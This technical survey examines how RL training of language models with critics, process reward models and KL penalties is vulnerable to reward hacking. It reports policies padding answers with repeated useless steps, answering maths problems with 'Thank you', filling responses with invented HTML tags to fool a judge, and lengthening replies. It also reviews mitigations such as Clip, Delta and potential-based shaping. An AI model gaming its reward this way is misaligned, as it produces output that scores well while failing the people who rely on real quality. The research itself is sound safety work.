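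The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later differences get. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a difference 10 tokens later gets 60% of its full weight, and one 100 tokens later gets 0.6%. A final reward therefore has almost no direct effect on tokens more than a few hundred positions before it.

This does no harm if the critic is accurate. Suppose a solution turns out to be correct, and the critic predicts a 0.3 chance of success before the key substitution and 0.8 after it. The substitution gets credit for the difference, +0.5, before the final reward arrives. If the critic is wrong, however, the training signal for early tokens comes mostly from its errors.

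For reasoning tasks with one final reward R, the standard setting is therefore γ = λ = 1, according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*. Nothing fades, and the sum reduces to

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

In the example, every token up to and including the substitution gets an advantage of 0.7, and every later token gets 0.2. The differences between tokens still come entirely from the critic. If the critic predicted 0.5 throughout, every token would get an advantage of 0.5, and PPO would assign credit no more precisely than GRPO.

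### Critics that miss the decisive step

On long chains of reasoning, critics often come close to that flat prediction. In the *SPPO* experiments, the critic distinguished right solutions from wrong ones only near the end. Wrong steps in the middle of a failed solution received little penalty, and the last steps of a successful one got almost no credit because the critic already predicted success. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks from 45.0% to 44.1%. A version that gave every token the same advantage, based on a prediction from the prompt alone, reached 48.1%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO raised the score from 52.5% to 56.4%, but the simpler version reached 58.1%.

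Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, measured the critic's errors at several points in each response. They estimated the true chance of success at each point by letting the policy finish the response many times from there. In one solution, the false claim that x = 0 was the only answer reduced the chance of success by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. Over all the responses, the critic predicted the direction of change no better than chance. It was correct 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end.

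The improved critic adds up a contribution from each token instead of predicting every value separately. Average maths scores on two models were 7.0 and 8.4 points higher with this critic than with ordinary PPO. But in a test with a fixed policy, it got the direction right only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. This difference is so small that it is unclear how much of the gain in scores came from better credit for individual steps.

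Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, explain why predictions flatten. With a single final reward, the critic trains toward the same target R at every token of a response. Its average squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = (R - m)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v)$$

Here m is the mean of the critic's predictions in the response, and Var(v) is their variance, which is zero when all the predictions are the same. Suppose a successful response has two positions with true values of 0.2 and 0.8. Predicting those values gives an error of 0.34, while predicting 0.5 at both gives 0.25. Over many responses through the same two positions, the true values would still give a lower average error, because most attempts from the first position fail. But in language, the same text rarely comes up twice. Neighbouring positions also share nearly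 all their text, so training on every token repeats almost the same update. Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per response, which reduced its error by 11% to 36% depending on the position and improved the policy.

A critic's prediction can stay flat when the model makes an error and still be accurate. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the critic's prediction did not fall at the error that later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the critic learning to predict whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is correct. A model that may still notice and repair a mistake can have a good chance of success after making it.

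### Process reward models and the repeated-step exploit

A *process reward model* (PRM) reads the problem and the solution so far, then scores the latest step. It is trained on solutions divided into steps, with a label for each step. People can supply the labels, as they did for PRM800K, a public dataset of maths solutions. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a cheaper method, in which another model finishes the solution eight times from each step. The step is labelled correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

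A step can get such a label without helping, because the label shows only that the problem is still solvable. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, the step gets a "correct" label 94% of the time. A step that repeats the previous one leaves the problem just as solvable, so it tends to get the same label.

To use the scores in PPO, training code adds each step's score to the reward at the step's last token. The final token also earns the reward for a right answer, and the KL penalty applies at every token as before. For a response with K steps and step scores $p_k$, the total is

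$$\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k + c\cdot \text{Correct} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gao and colleagues set α to 1 and c to 5. Leaving the penalty aside, the sum makes it profitable to add steps:

| Response | Step scores | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 useful steps, right answer | 5 × 0.95 | 5 | 9.75 |
| The same, plus 20 repeated steps | 5 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.9 | 5 | 27.75 |
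| 25 correct but useless steps, wrong answer | 25 × 0.9 | 0 | 22.5 |

A model can raise its total reward by adding poor steps, as long as each one scores above zero. One of Gao and colleagues' trained models, asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, wrote a few plausible steps such as "Establish formula" and then a long series of fragments such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing". The PRM gave the fragments low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but the response still received a total of 146.42. A right answer could have contributed at most 5 of those points.

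The experiment used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and measured accuracy on the MATH benchmark from the model's most probable answer to each problem. Accuracy was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training with only the reward for right answers. When the summed PRM scores were added to that reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Adding a learned score for the whole solution instead gave 30.6%, the same as the reward for right answers alone.

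Other papers report the same exploit. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a PRM checked whether each sentence was faithful to a source text, and the policy learned to write faithful sentences that added no information. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies often "farm" dense rewards by repeating early steps that earn partial credit. Both papers add a penalty for repetition, which works only when the program or model checking for repetition detects it.

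### Making the extra steps worthless

Obvious corrections for length do not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues added useless text to a correct solution and compared the total rewards of the two versions. When they subtracted a fixed penalty for each step, the padded solution could still score higher. Dividing the total by the number of steps stopped most of the padding from raising the score, but the padded solution still scored higher when its final sentence was repeated enough times.

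Their first solution, *Clip*, clips the reward, not the probability ratio. It subtracts a threshold η from each step score and caps the result at zero:

$$p_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With η = 0.9, a step scored 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a fragment scored 0.2 gets −0.7, so adding steps can no longer raise the total reward.

The second, *Delta*, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0. The sum *telescopes*, meaning that the scores in between cancel, and leaves 0.9, the first step's score. Starting from any later step except the last, the rewards add up to that step's score, however many steps follow.

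| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| With summed PRM scores | 11.2% |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Clip and Delta stopped the collapse, but the PRM then contributed little. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding PRM scores with both corrections changed MATH accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with rewarding only correct answers. When the models sampled their answers at random, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points.

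### Potential-based shaping

The idea of a telescoping reward is much older. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add dense rewards without changing which policy is best. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns every state a number Φ, its potential, and rewards each step by the change:

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$$

With γ = 1, a PRM might supply a potential of 0.5 for the problem alone, 0.7 after the first step and 0.9 after the second. A third step that repeats the second leaves the potential at 0.9. When the response ends, the potential is zero by definition. The rewards are therefore +0.2, +0.2, 0 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5. Every response to this problem gets the same total, regardless of its length or correctness, so only the reward for the answer can make one response score higher than another.

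Delta lacks this guarantee. Its total reward from any step onward includes that step's own score, so a high-scoring step that leads nowhere can earn more than a lower-scoring step that leads to the answer. Under potential-based shaping, the total reward from state $s_k$ onward is the final reward minus $\Phi(s_k)$, and nothing the policy writes next can change $\Phi(s_k)$.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, checked how much this matters on about 84,000 existing responses to 5,750 multiple-choice questions. Each line of reasoning had a label of +1 or −1. They added up the labels and the reward for a right answer, then found the responses with the highest total for each question. About 30% of these gave a wrong answer, typically after a long, plausible chain of reasoning whose many good lines outweighed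 the missing reward at the end. With Delta, about 21% of the top responses were wrong.

Two other corrections brought it to zero. The simpler one subtracts the response's average label from each line's label, so that the labels add up to zero. The other changes the rewards only as much as needed to keep right answers ahead of wrong ones. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model, so their analysis shows that summed step rewards can favour wrong answers, but not how quickly a policy would find such answers or whether the corrections would help it learn.

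Using a PRM as a potential is safe, but it limits what the PRM can add to training. With λ = 1, PPO's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, and a potential is subtracted in the same way. The PRM therefore serves the same function as the critic. It can make the training signal less noisy, but it cannot teach the policy to prefer one kind of reasoning unless that reasoning also earns a higher final reward.

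### DeepSeek-R1 and two attempts to rescue process rewards

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the reasoning model R1 in early 2025, trained it with verifiable rewards and listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes three obstacles to using PRMs and reports that DeepSeek had reached similar conclusions. First, reasoning does not divide naturally into steps, and it is often unclear whether a step counts as right, since a failed attempt may usefully rule out an approach. Second, a PRM that stays fixed while the policy changes is vulnerable to reward hacking, but retraining it requires new step labels. Third, building a PRM adds an expensive stage to training.

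Cheng and colleagues blamed the sum. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, brings this rule into training by replacing the sum of future step scores with their minimum. Steps after the worst one get nothing. For a four-step solution with an error in the third step, the two rules compare as follows:

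| Step | PRM score | Sum of scores from here on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 (error) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The sum rewards the first two steps most and gives the error a small positive value. Both columns leave out the baseline that training subtracts. PURE treats the solution as a failure up to and including the error. In practice, it approximates the minimum with a weighted sum that puts most of the weight on the lowest scores.

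Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. When they summed the PRM's scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. The PRM gave high scores to steps that planned a solution, so the policy learned to write plans and never carry them out. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With PURE and no reward for right answers, the best saved version of the model reached 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% with verifiable rewards alone. Training on PRM scores also took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

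But the policy also hacked PURE in every run that used it on its own. From training step 270 in one run, the policy answered maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Taking the minimum means that extra steps can't raise the reward, but it also favours responses with few steps, because each further step could lower the minimum. If each step of a genuine solution independently has a 95% chance of a good score, a ten-step solution has only about a 60% chance of good scores on every step.

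Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. But the same combination failed in a run with doubled process rewards. After step 360, the answer check began accepting many long, highly repetitive responses as correct. These responses earned full reward, and within five gradient steps the policy collapsed into repetition.

Cui and colleagues kept the sum and worked on the fixed reward model. Their method, PRIME, uses an *implicit* PRM, which is itself a language model $\pi_\phi$. The reward for a token compares the probability it gives the token with the reference model's:

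$$r_\phi(y_t) = b\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The constant b, set to 0.05, only scales the reward and is unrelated to a KL penalty. If $\pi_\phi$ assigns a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the token's reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the total reward over a whole response predicts whether the answer is right. This requires only the results of the answer check, not step labels, so PRIME can update the reward model on every new batch of rollouts.

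A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 240 steps with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and programming benchmarks, against 36.9% with only the reward for right answers. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. To test the effect of updating the PRM, Cui and colleagues also ran training with a frozen PRM that had learned from 500,000 extra examples. The frozen PRM was accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones at first, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed, while that of the updated PRMs rose.

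They also tested subtracting the implicit PRM's running total from the final reward, as one would a critic's prediction. This is as safe as using the PRM as a potential, but it helped much less than adding its scores as rewards. When the scores are added as rewards, the PRM's score for the whole response counts toward the total, so a policy can in principle exploit it, and the protection comes from retraining the PRM.

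*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticizes the implicit PRM because it learns from whole responses but scores unfinished ones, and nothing in its training makes those partial scores accurate. Cheng and colleagues add that the method still depends heavily on verifiable rewards. PRIME can therefore easily retrain its reward model on tasks where a program can check the answer, but those are the tasks where developers least need a learned reward.

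Later methods have moved further from rewarding individual steps. *Step-GRPO*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, combines the PRM's step scores into a single reward for the response, which shrinks as the number of steps grows. If every step scores 0.9, a five-step response gets a reward of 0.44 and a twenty-step response gets 0.29. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this reward, along with rewards for correct answers and format, solved 36.7% of the AIME 2024 contest problems, up from 28.7% before the training.

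*FIPO* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) starts from a verifiable reward and gives a token more weight if training has made the text after it more probable. It uses neither a PRM nor a critic, so there is no learned step score that a policy could collect by repeating itself. On Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 56–58%, compared with 50% for DAPO, and the average response grew from about 4,000 to over 10,000 tokens. Without a safeguard against extreme weights, training broke down at around step 70.

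### Whether clipping and the KL penalty were active

In three of these studies, the training runs differed in how they computed the dense reward while the limits on the policy stayed the same:

| Study | Ratio clipping | KL penalty β | Change to the reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Could act (four minibatches per batch) | 0.1 | Summed scores replaced by Clip and Delta | MATH accuracy of 31.4% instead of 11.2% |
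| Cheng and colleagues | Nothing to clip (one gradient step per batch) | 0.001 | Sum replaced by minimum | Hacking at step 270 instead of collapse at step 25 |
| Cui and colleagues | Could act (four gradient steps per batch) | 0 | Frozen PRM replaced by an updated one | PRM accuracy rose instead of falling |

Gao and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test because it combined PPO with a substantial KL penalty. Within one pass through the data, the policy still learned to repeat useless steps, which may have added more to the reward than to the penalty. At β = 0.1, a useless step that scores 0.9 raises the total reward if it adds less than 9 nats of divergence from the reference model. A repeated step can add much less than that, because language models readily continue a repetition once it has begun. Suppose a repeated step has ten tokens, the policy writes them with certainty, and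 the reference model gives each a probability of 0.9. The step then adds 1.05 nats, which lowers the total reward by 0.11 points. Each further repetition brings the same net gain, so the total keeps rising until the response reaches the length limit.

In this example, β would have to exceed about 0.85 for the KL penalty to outweigh the reward from repetition. At that value, the 5 points for a right answer would offset the penalty for at most 5.9 nats of divergence over the whole response. That limit could also prevent the policy from learning better ways to reason.

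The other two studies provide less evidence about the penalty. Cheng and colleagues' penalty could hardly have discouraged "Thank you", because at β = 0.001 it subtracts only about 0.014 points from a reply to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million. Cui and colleagues used no penalty, and their frozen PRM lost accuracy even though ratio clipping could act in every iteration.

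None of these studies varied the strength of the KL penalty under dense rewards, so they cannot show whether a larger β would have prevented the hacking without limiting useful learning too much. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers the nearest comparison, but its learned judge scored whole responses. The policies hacked the judge in similar ways without a penalty and at all four strengths tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

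## Does a KL constraint protect a learned reward model?

The argument that a KL penalty protects a learned reward model consists of four claims:

1. The reward model is accurate on responses like those in its training data.
2. Its errors grow as the policy moves away from such responses.
3. The KL divergence from the reference model measures how far the policy has moved.
4. Limiting this divergence therefore limits how much the policy can exploit the errors.

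A large enough KL penalty always prevents the policy from exploiting the reward model, but it does so by keeping the policy from changing, which also prevents learning. The penalty is therefore useful only if it produces a better model than stopping the same training run earlier would.

### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have been too expensive, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then used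 PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters on each proxy's scores, without a KL penalty in most runs, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

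The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and R is zero at the start. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The slope is zero at log d = a/b − 1, where the gold score peaks with a gain of b times d. The score falls back to its starting level when d is e times its value at the peak, or equivalently when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there. For example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the score peaks at 55 nats with a gain of 1.5, and the gain is gone at 403 nats. If b is 0.25 instead, the score peaks at only 16 nats with a gain of 1.0. A slightly worse reward model can therefore need a much tighter KL limit, so no single limit suits every reward model.

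Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

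Gao and colleagues think the fall in true reward comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to prefer length even where extra length no longer helps. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so the true reward rises only half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls.

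The gold model stands in for people, but it belongs to the same family as the proxies, so the models may share errors. A policy that exploits a shared error looks as if it has improved.

### Errors close to the training data and far from it

A reward model can be consistently wrong even on responses like those in its training data. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained one on 22,065 human comparisons of assistant responses. On held-out comparisons, it agreed with people 70.1% of the time. It agreed in 86.8% of cases where people had preferred the longer response, but in only 39.3% where they had preferred the shorter one, which is worse than guessing. A policy can exploit this error by writing somewhat longer responses that still resemble the training data.

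A reward model's errors tend to grow as the policy moves away from the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tracked how accurately a proxy reward model judged the policy's own responses during training, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. The policy was Pythia 1B, a small open model trained to summarize Reddit posts. Under ordinary training with a variant of GRPO, the proxy's accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the KL divergence grew.

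With their own training method, however, accuracy stayed around 60% and was higher than under ordinary training at every KL divergence they compared. The reward model's errors therefore depend on the direction the policy moves as well as the distance.

### What the KL divergence leaves out

Gao and colleagues also tested *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. The KL divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

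Best-of-n improved the gold score, and later damaged it, at much smaller KL divergences than PPO did. When the researchers compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different training methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, such as a switch from American to British spelling, where every affected word adds to the divergence. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little to the divergence.

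Ackermann and colleagues provide further evidence in their 2026 paper on gradient regularization. They tested *reference resets*, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, so that the KL penalty starts again from zero. If training reached the optimum before each reset, the first two rounds would give

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

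After i rounds, the optimum is the same as with a fixed reference model and a coefficient of β/i. In theory, then, resets only weaken the penalty and should lead to more reward hacking.

In practice they usually raised the true reward. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's summary of a Reddit post to the human-written one:

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
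|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

On Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also tried lowering β with a fixed reference, but no value worked as well as resetting the reference. The two methods should have the same optimum, but they produced policies of quite different quality, so how the policy reaches a given distance from the reference matters too.

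Their explanation concerns how abruptly the proxy reward changes. A judge may give a wrong answer a high score because of some odd formatting, and a slight change to the formatting removes the advantage. The true quality of similar responses seldom differs so much, so a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error. They prove a version of this. Suppose that in a fraction P of response pairs, the true rewards differ by at most m while the proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than m. The reward model's average loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

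$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(m)\big)^2 P$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. With K = 3, m = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.02 nats per comparison.

During training with resets, the gradient became smaller once the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell with it. This suggested a more direct method, *gradient regularization*, which penalizes the squared length of the gradient:

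$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the regularization. The training code computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update so that training favours flatter regions. This adds little time to each step. In one maths experiment, the regularization lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

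The theory assumes continuous actions, but language models choose among discrete tokens. It also doesn't cover evenly spread errors, which could include a consistent preference for longer answers.

### Whether the penalty does more than stop training early

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score there was the same as if they had stopped an unpenalized run at that divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

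Later experiments show large benefits from the penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts with PPO. They used either an ordinary reward model or a "pessimistic" one, retrained to give lower scores to responses it might be overrating. A larger language model compared the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from reference (nats) |
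|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The starting model won 25.6% of its comparisons, so training on the ordinary reward model without a penalty made it much worse. These figures describe only the final policies. The unpenalized run may have produced a good policy before it reached 193 nats, in which case early stopping would have worked as well.

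Ackermann and colleagues help separate the two explanations, because they used early stopping in every run of their comparison on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and tuned the strength of each kind of regularization separately. The last column of the table comes from a different experiment, in which a small language model judged answers to school maths problems and the researchers then measured the policy's true accuracy.

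| Regularization | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | Maths with a judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 67.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, the KL penalty beat unregularized training at all three sizes, even though both used early stopping. The penalty therefore helped here in ways that early stopping did not, contrary to Gao and colleagues' result. The difference may come from the algorithm, the models or the tuning. GPT-4.1 Nano both labeled the preferences and made the final judgments, so these win rates measure the reward that the proxy was meant to imitate.

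In the maths experiment, training without regularization led to responses full of needless brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly even though it had been given the correct answer. The policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, whereas with the KL penalty it rose to 55.5%. Gradient regularization did better than the penalty in all four columns. Reference resets, which had done very well on summaries, were about level with a fixed reference on the two smaller AlpacaFarm models and worse on the largest.

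The benefit of a penalty depends on its strength. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward collapsed at β = 0.001. A penalty helped less in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model to reach a target number by arithmetic, with a learned reward model scoring its solutions. Without a penalty, accuracy improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. They report that a strong penalty held back learning and a weak one did not prevent the decline.

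Choosing β well therefore requires some measure of the true reward. Ono and colleagues used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, and Ackermann and colleagues ran a search for each model size. Developers who train on human preferences have no gold model, so they need new human judgments or an independent benchmark to tune the penalty.

Of the four claims, the one about growing errors holds up best as a general tendency, at least under ordinary training. The claim that the reward model is accurate near its training data is true only on average, as the preference for length shows. KL divergence is useful for measuring how far the policy moves within one training set-up, but not for comparing methods. The conclusion that limiting KL limits exploitation is true only in a weaker form. With a given reward model and a well-chosen β, the penalty can prevent a collapse and sometimes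 gives a better model than early stopping, but it does not ensure that the reward gained within the limit reflects real improvement.

### Whether limits on each update help

Gao and colleagues describe PPO as having an implicit KL penalty against the old policy, which slows the drift from the starting model. This implicit penalty seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty toward the starting model, and they could not explain why.

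The gap between proxy and gold scores was wider in the PPO runs that added an explicit KL penalty than in those that did not. Because all of the runs used PPO, the comparison does not show whether clipping itself reduces exploitation. Testing that would have required varying the clipping range.

There is also reason to expect that slower updates give little lasting protection. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew at a roughly steady rate. If the gold score depends only on d, halving the size of each step doubles the time until the score peaks, but the score still reaches the same peak and then falls.

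Chen and colleagues varied the clipping range when training Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with PPO, and looked for a kind of reward hacking in which responses get longer without getting better. Because their judge, GPT-4, may also favour long answers, they compared settings by the best score reached at each average response length. The score is 50 when a policy wins as often as it loses against the starting model, and it rises by one for each percentage point by which wins exceed losses.

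| Setting | Values tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.0025 to 0.02 | A larger β kept responses shorter but lowered the score |
| Ratio clipping range ε | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Smaller ranges gained about 2.5 points when reward clipping was off |
| Share of off-policy samples | 0%, 50%, 87.5% | More off-policy samples made long responses more likely |
| Reward clipping | None, or at ±2 or ±4 | The right cap helped, but it needed tuning |

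The ratio clipping result is direct evidence that a tighter limit on each update can reduce length exploitation, but the gain was small and depended on other settings. When the reward was also clipped, ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.4 both did better than ε = 0.2, so the trend was no longer consistent. Reward clipping also made the KL coefficient matter much less.

The experiment with off-policy samples suggests the opposite. With 0% off-policy samples, the policy takes only one step per batch, so ratio clipping never takes effect. At response lengths close to the starting model's, this setting gave better scores than the settings where clipping could take effect. Fresh samples seem to have mattered more than the clipping range. All runs ended after 702 updates, so the study cannot show whether tighter clipping would only have delayed the exploitation.

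In a recent experiment, reward hacking continued despite limits on each update. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on clinical counselling and on creative writing. Their training objective included DPPO's limit on each update and a KL regularizer from the Kimi K2.5 recipe, which does not necessarily penalize divergence from the starting model. When the reward model was the only source of reward, its scores kept rising while results on outside benchmarks first improved and then declined. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The researchers did not vary the limits, so tighter ones might have slowed the hacking.

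### Repairing the reward instead

A KL penalty does not improve the proxy reward, so several recent methods change the reward or how training uses it, instead of relying on a limit on the policy.

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the reward for length. Their reward model has two outputs whose sum predicts human preferences. Training pushes one output to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. A rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some bias remained, since when people preferred the shorter response, the new reward model scored it higher only 45.4% of the time. A reward model that ignores length can still have other flaws, and when Fu and colleagues later tested this method with PPO on another model and dataset, it failed to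 prevent reward hacking.

Xu and colleagues train a pessimistic reward model without anyone having to identify the flaw in advance. Their method repeatedly draws 64 responses from the starting model and picks the one the reward model scores highest, since that one is most likely to be overrated. It then lowers that response's score relative to an ordinary one, while keeping the reward model's predictions close to the human preferences in the data. With this reward model, PPO did better without a KL penalty than with one, and the resulting policy performed well at a KL distance of 114 nats, which a tight KL limit would have ruled out. On summaries, the policy scored only slightly higher than PPO with the ordinary reward model and a penalty, at 40.8% against 40.2%. The gap was larger on writing positive film reviews, at 98.3% against 91.8%.

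Fu and colleagues keep the reward model but limit what a high score can earn. They noticed that hacking often set in once the proxy reward passed a certain level, about 6 points in one experiment. Their method, Preference As Reward, passes the difference between the response's score and a reference response's score through the logistic function:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 6 points above it gets 0.998, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. Bounding the reward this way gave a higher win rate than PPO with β = 0.1 at a similar proxy reward. It also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger at any given β, because the policy can gain only about half a point over its starting level. In the same tests, clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running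 average did not stop the hacking.

Ono and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and reduce the influence of scores that seem unreliable. What matters most for an update, they argue, is whether the advantage has the right sign, since a wrong sign makes a bad response more likely. Many reward models compute the score in their last layer as a weighted sum of features $h$. For each response, the method calculates how much the weights would have to change to flip the sign of the advantage A:

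$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h - \bar h\|}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the features over the responses to the same prompt. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − c/Δ, with a threshold c that it sets for each batch. Suppose c is 0.02 and two responses have features at a distance of 10 from the average. If the first has an advantage of 0.5, Δ is 0.05 and the update keeps 60% of the advantage. If the second has an advantage of 0.1, Δ is 0.01 and the factor is −1, so the update reverses direction.

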